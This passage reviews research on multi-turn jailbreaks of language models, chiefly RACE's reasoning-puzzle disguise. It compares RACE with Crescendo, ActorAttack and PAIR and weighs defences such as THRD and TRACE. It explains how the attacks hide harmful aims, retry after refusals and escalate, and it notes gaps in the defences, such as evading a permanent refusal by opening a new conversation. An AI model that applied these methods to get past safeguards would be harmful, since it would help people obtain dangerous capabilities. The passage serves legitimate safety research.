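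Liu and colleagues propose a defence against the kind of disguise RACE uses. A second model works out what the user is actually asking for and whether a faithful answer would give them a harmful capability. It blocks high-risk requests and passes on the rest, where possible without the surrounding puzzle or story. For doubtful requests it also limits how long the target can reason, and it checks the answers afterwards. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the defence cut the success rates of the five attacks from 57–100% to 0–12%. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, the share wrongly blocked or refused rose from 11.4% to 12.0% for Gemini and from 4.8% to 8.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini.

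RACE was not among the five attacks, and the defence analyses a prompt rather than the course of a conversation. Removing a puzzle should help if the message contains the harmful aim, but it would help less with a later message that only asks for more detail on something the model has already said.

Reminders may also work less well on reasoning models. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that open reasoning models could identify harmful requests almost perfectly when asked to classify them, yet often answered them anyway. The models still gave harmful answers at a substantial rate when told to analyse the user's intent first. In one example, the model called a request unethical and then carried it out. The paper attributes this to training on mathematics and programming, which teaches a model to understand a problem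 and go straight on to solving it.

To fix this, they retrained open reasoning models on 1,000 examples that add a judgement of harm between those two steps. The models became much safer and lost little of their other abilities. They did not test the method against RACE, and the added step can help only if the model recognises the disguised request as harmful, since otherwise it will go on to solve the puzzle.

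### Defences that follow the conversation

Since RACE's publication, several groups have built defences that take earlier turns into account. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, describe one that needs no retraining. It scores the current message from 1 to 5 for risk, checks the conversation so far for signs of a developing attack, and checks whether the model's last answer could help someone cause harm. It combines the three in a running score:

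F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × √(αh² + βr²).

Here *R* is the risk of the current message, *h* and *r* are the warnings from the conversation and from the last answer (zero if there is none), and *α* and *β* are weights. The multiplier is 1 when the current message looks harmless and 0 when it looks as dangerous as possible. History therefore counts most when the latest message looks harmless, which makes the score well suited to detecting attacks like RACE. The system applies a further penalty if the score keeps rising. It refuses when the score exceeds 3.5, and after one refusal it refuses everything else in that conversation.

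Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, against two automated multi-turn attacks, X-Teaming and Tempest. THRD cut their success rates from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%. Two single-turn defences, applied separately to each message, did almost as well against Tempest but let X-Teaming succeed in 17.5% to 86.2% of cases. In more than 70% of the X-Teaming conversations, THRD first refused at the second turn or later, so checking only the opening message would have missed most of them.

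The measured drawbacks were modest except for the delay. Accuracy on general knowledge and school mathematics fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, and wrongful refusals on XSTest rose by 2.8 points on both models. The checks took about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 on Llama, which is too slow for most chat products. XSTest also consists of single questions, so it does not measure the effect of permanent refusal in a long conversation, where one early false alarm blocks the user from continuing.

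The THRD paper cites RACE but does not test the defence against it. The permanent refusal would disable RACE's rejection feedback, which depends on trying again after a refusal. In the Llama tests, removing this rule raised X-Teaming's success rate on HarmBench from 1.6% to 5.2%, so most of the protection came from the other checks. An attacker could get around the rule by opening a new conversation, though RACE as published does not do this. THRD also examines each answer only after the user has received it and uses the result at the next turn, so this check cannot stop an attack that obtains the harmful content in the final answer.

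*TRACE* builds the monitoring into the target model. Miah and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B to write a short analysis before each answer. The model lists signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or a claimed academic purpose, and rates both an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation. It then answers fully, answers with caution, or refuses. The training data included 4,000 conversations from five multi-turn attacks and harmless conversations, some on sensitive subjects.

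The average success rate across seven attacks fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, and the model still fully answered 93.3% of harmless requests, about the same as before. The success rates of the two attacks not used in training fell from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%. The same training gave a similar result on Qwen3 8B. TRACE therefore looks less protective than THRD but less disruptive to harmless requests, although the two evaluations used different attack settings and judges. Its main drawback is that only someone who can retrain the model can use it.

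The seven attacks did not include RACE, and a defence's results on other attacks are a poor guide to how well it would work against RACE. With NBF, a conversation filter that Miah and colleagues used for comparison, one attack succeeded 7.5% of the time and another 87.4%. On *MultiBreak*, a 2026 benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, two earlier defences lowered success rates but left them "noticeably above zero" on every model tested.

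RACE's speed could make it particularly difficult for TRACE. Under attack, the retrained model detected signs of manipulation in only 4% of first turns, rising to 85% by the seventh. RACE has a default limit of three turns, so it may finish before the model detects anything. None of TRACE's eleven signs of manipulation is specifically a reasoning puzzle, though several, including splitting a task into harmless-looking parts, could apply to one.

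## How RACE compares with Crescendo and other multi-turn attacks

Multi-turn jailbreaks are usually compared with Crescendo, from *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024). A Crescendo conversation starts with a harmless or slightly suspicious question. Each later message builds on the model's last reply and goes a little further. If the model refuses, Crescendo removes that exchange from the conversation and tries again, according to *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026).

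### What RACE shares with Crescendo

In both RACE and Crescendo, a language model writes the attacker's messages, reads each reply before writing the next message, and tries again after a refusal. RACE's later turns also resemble Crescendo's, since they mostly ask for more detail on something the target model has already said.

Li and colleagues sort multi-turn jailbreaks into four overlapping types: attacks that escalate a dialogue, revise their strategy, explore several branches of a conversation, or split the attacker's goal across separate sessions. They assign both RACE and Crescendo to the first two types. Their finer classification of RACE is inconsistent. In the text, they group it with attacks that break a task into harmless-looking parts, but in a table they group it with attacks that manipulate context.

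RACE differs from Crescendo mainly in its reasoning disguise. Crescendo starts at some distance from its harmful aim and approaches it gradually, whereas RACE puts the aim into its first problem, in a form that the model may not recognise. A monitor that looks for a steady rise in risk should therefore work better against Crescendo than against RACE.

RACE's state machine mainly adds a formal description of a control loop that other multi-turn attacks also have. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues describe every multi-turn attack as having a controller that decides whether to continue, retry, start again or stop. Crescendo's controller responds to refusals, much as RACE's does.

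A larger difference is that RACE uses the target model as its own attacker, which affects how to read the scores. *MJ* (2026) groups RACE and Crescendo among attacks that need no training and notes that such attacks rely heavily on the attacker model's abilities. In Crescendo's original experiments, GPT-4 was the attacker against every target. In RACE the attacker changes with the target, so the success rate reflects both how easily the model is jailbroken and how well it writes attacks. Llama 3 8B had the lowest RACE success rate of the seven conventional models on both benchmarks, which could mean that it resists attacks well or that it writes them poorly.

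### The rivals in the RACE paper

Neither version of the RACE paper tests Crescendo, and the EMNLP version does not cite it. Ying and colleagues compared RACE with six other attacks, of which three also run within one continuous conversation:

- ActorAttack approaches a harmful subject indirectly, through a network of characters linked to it.
- Chain of Attack plans a series of messages and revises them according to how close in meaning the conversation is to its aim.
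- CIA (Contextual Interaction Attack) asks preliminary questions to build up a favourable context.

The other three, PAIR, TAP and DeepInception, use separate conversations. PAIR and TAP keep rewriting a message until it works, and DeepInception hides the request in layers of fiction. The comparison leaves out X-Teaming, in which several models work together to plan and carry out an attack.

These are the average success rates:

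| Attack | AdvBench subset, conventional models | HarmBench, conventional models | AdvBench subset, reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 89.7% | 64.7% | 83.3% |
| ActorAttack | 84.0% | 60.8% | 78.0% |
| TAP | 71.7% | 53.4% | 47.3% |
| PAIR | 61.1% | 37.2% | 22.7% |
| CIA | 52.6% | 40.8% | 41.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 52.0% | 30.1% | 32.7% |
| DeepInception | 46.6% | 26.0% | 18.7% |

RACE has the highest average in every column, but its lead over ActorAttack is small. On the reasoning models, the lead is two to eight percentage points, or one to four requests out of 50. The two attacks tied at 94% on GPT-4o with the AdvBench subset, and ActorAttack beat RACE by about one request in 400 on Gemma 2 with HarmBench.

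A gap of this size on any one model could be chance, but RACE did better in 15 of the 17 pairings of model and benchmark, so it was probably somewhat more effective in this set-up. The 15 results are not independent, because they come from the same requests and the same unnamed judge.

ActorAttack appears only in the EMNLP version, and Ying and colleagues did not fully update the text to reflect it. They still name TAP as the strongest rival and cite its 88% on GPT-4o, although ActorAttack reached 94% on that model and beat TAP in all but two of the 17 pairings. RACE's average lead on the AdvBench subset is 18 points over TAP but less than six over ActorAttack.

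The paper also describes RACE's advantage as more pronounced on HarmBench, where it reached 62.3 points. That figure is the gap between RACE and DeepInception, the weakest rival, on GPT-4o. However, RACE's average lead over each of the six rivals was smaller on HarmBench than on the AdvBench subset.

### A later study that runs both attacks

Only one later study, *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), appears to have tested RACE and Crescendo side by side. It ran both attacks on 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with the same HarmBench requests, DeepSeek-V3.2 as the attacker and GPT-4o mini as the judge. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance with the harmful request, counted as a success.

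RACE averaged 52.2% and Crescendo 44.5%. RACE did better on 12 models, Crescendo did better on seven, and they tied on one. Which attack is stronger depends a good deal on the target model. RACE led by 44.0% to 12.0% on Qwen3-Max, while Crescendo led by 94.5% to 69.0% on GLM-4.6.

This version of RACE may not closely match the original. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the attacker throughout, whereas in the original the target model attacked itself. Wang and colleagues call RACE multi-turn in their introduction, but one of their tables lists it as a single-turn attack based on gradient or genetic optimisation, which does not fit its published design. They also do not state a common limit on queries, so one attack may have been allowed more than the other.

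In the same experiments, PAIR averaged 75.5% and beat RACE on 19 of the 20 models. This reverses another result from the RACE paper, in which Ying and colleagues found RACE about 28 points ahead of PAIR on both benchmarks. Differences in models, attackers, judges and implementation could all have contributed to the reversal.

### How budgets and judges change the ranking

The *MT-JailBench* experiments show how much such choices matter. Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks against four target models, using 159 HarmBench requests. They tested Crescendo, Chain of Attack, X-Teaming, Foot-in-the-Door (which plans a series of small steps towards the harmful request) and ActorBreaker (from the group behind ActorAttack).

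They first gave each attack its original settings, with up to 50 messages to the target. They then imposed a common limit of ten messages, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter test, in which three judges all had to agree that the attack had succeeded. These are the success rates on GPT-4o:

| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Ten messages, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Ten messages, three judges |
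|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo rose from fourth place to first when all the attacks were tested under the same conditions. It also came first on both Llama models and second, behind X-Teaming, on GPT-5, where it had originally been last. The smaller budget lowered ActorBreaker's success rate by 20 to 36 points, depending on the target, but changed Crescendo's by no more than five. Stricter judging lowered Foot-in-the-Door's rate by 59 to 69 points and Crescendo's by only five to nine.

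Part of the loss under stricter judging may occur because attacks stop as soon as their own lenient judge reports success, when further turns might have produced a response that passes a stricter one. RACE also stops when it registers a success, so the same could happen to it.

RACE averages 3.6 messages per attack, well within the limit of ten, so a low limit might hurt it less than it would hurt ActorAttack. But a benchmark that counted RACE's rehearsals would record a much higher total for it, and one that ignored them would allow it a form of practice that its rivals don't have.

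Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, allowed each attack a single attempt per request and judged only the model's last answer. ActorAttack averaged just 9.6% on HarmBench across three models, compared with 37.3% for X-Teaming and 40.9% for Crescendo. The choice of judge explains much of ActorAttack's low score. On GPT-oss-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, they scored attacks on the full AdvBench set in three ways:

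- When any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, ActorAttack scored 88.3% and Crescendo 58.5%.
- Under HarmBench's own classifier, ActorAttack scored 19.2% and Crescendo 40.2%.
- Under the strictest judge, a language model that checked whether the answer satisfied the original request, ActorAttack scored 6.5% and Crescendo 21.2%.

Feng and colleagues attribute ActorAttack's fall to drift, in which the target keeps answering but the conversation moves on to something harmless. In one case, an attempt to get instructions for identity theft ended with a question about the history of security practices. RACE's exploration module is meant to prevent this drift, so a stricter judge could conceivably widen RACE's lead over ActorAttack, though nobody appears to have tested this.

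The *SEMA* results have their own biases. Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, and they developed most of the other attacks' conversations against GPT-4.1 mini, then reused the same messages on other targets. This reuse puts attacks that adapt to each reply at a disadvantage, but it cannot fully explain ActorAttack's poor results, since ActorAttack scored only 11.5% on GPT-4.1 mini itself.

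Average success rates from five studies, all on requests from HarmBench, show how unstable the rankings are:

| Study | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Chain of Attack | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | 60.8% | not tested | 30.1% | 64.7% |
| *GRAF* | 66.3% | 8.9% | 10.3% | not tested |
| *OpenRT* | 48.4% | 44.5% | 12.6% | 52.2% |
| *SEMA*, one attempt | 9.6% | 40.9% | 16.4% | not tested |
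| *MT-JailBench*, ten messages, three judges | 16.7% (ActorBreaker) | 48.8% | 32.7% | not tested |

*GRAF* (2025), a paper on another multi-turn attack, puts ActorAttack more than 57 points ahead of Crescendo, while *SEMA* puts it 31 points behind. The two studies used different target models and different implementations of the attacks. *GRAF*, for example, used a version of Crescendo from a third-party toolkit. RACE's four-point lead over ActorAttack on HarmBench is small compared with the differences between these studies' results.

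### Whether the turns themselves matter

A multi-turn attack makes more attempts than a single message, gives the model more context, and can arrange that context to lead towards the harmful request. Its success may come mostly from the extra attempts rather than from the context.

Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on RACE, tried to separate these explanations by comparing direct requests, reworded retries and Foot-in-the-Door. On GPT-4o, a direct request succeeded 12% of the time, up to ten reworded retries of the same request succeeded 18% of the time, and Foot-in-the-Door succeeded 71% of the time. Across four models, retrying raised the success rate by two to six percentage points over a direct request, and Foot-in-the-Door raised it by 39 to 62.

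This is good evidence that persistence alone is not enough. It is weaker evidence about the role of context, because the two conditions differed in how visible the harm was as well as in how the conversation was organised. Every retry repeated the harmful request openly, whereas Foot-in-the-Door started with safe questions.

A second experiment controlled for context better. Li and colleagues asked seven open models a series of preliminary questions before the harmful request, keeping the number of turns constant. The average success rate was 89% when the questions grew steadily more severe, 77% when they were all mild, and 60% when they were of mixed severity in random order.

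The order of the questions clearly mattered on average, since the random series used the same severity levels as the rising one. But mild questions without any escalation came within 12 points of the best result, and on two of the seven models they did just as well. Accumulated context may therefore explain much of the success, at least on these older and mostly small models. Li and colleagues are more cautious in the body of their paper than in the abstract, concluding that organisation contributes something beyond the volume of context in the two attacks they tested.

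In a related test in *SEMA*, Feng and colleagues trained attackers to use different numbers of turns. Success rose up to seven turns and fell at ten. The total length of the attacker's messages followed the same pattern, so the test cannot separate the effect of turns from that of length.

In the *OpenRT* experiments, PAIR, which starts a new conversation for each attempt, had a higher average success rate than RACE, Crescendo or ActorAttack. This is evidence that an attack can do well without a long conversation. X-Teaming did better still, at 89.3%. PAIR and X-Teaming both revise their approach in response to the target's answers, so adapting may matter more than keeping everything in one conversation. However, the attacks did not have equal budgets, so PAIR's result could also be due to more attempts.

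Li and colleagues found that X-Teaming worked better when it could adapt. They tested three versions with the same limits on turns and retries. The version with one fixed plan had an average success rate of 51% across four targets. The average rose to 60% when an algorithm chose between several plans based on the judge's scores, and to 74% when a language model chose after reading the whole conversation. RACE's rejection feedback also relies on a language model reading earlier exchanges, so RACE may well benefit in the same way.

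None of these experiments tests whether RACE's puzzles help. The closest is a test on ActorAttack, in which removing what Li and colleagues call "reasoning chains" sharply lowered the success rate on all three targets. The attacker uses these chains to plan a path towards the harmful request, whereas RACE gives the reasoning task to the target. The result therefore suggests that careful planning by the attacker helps, and RACE and ActorAttack both rely on such planning.
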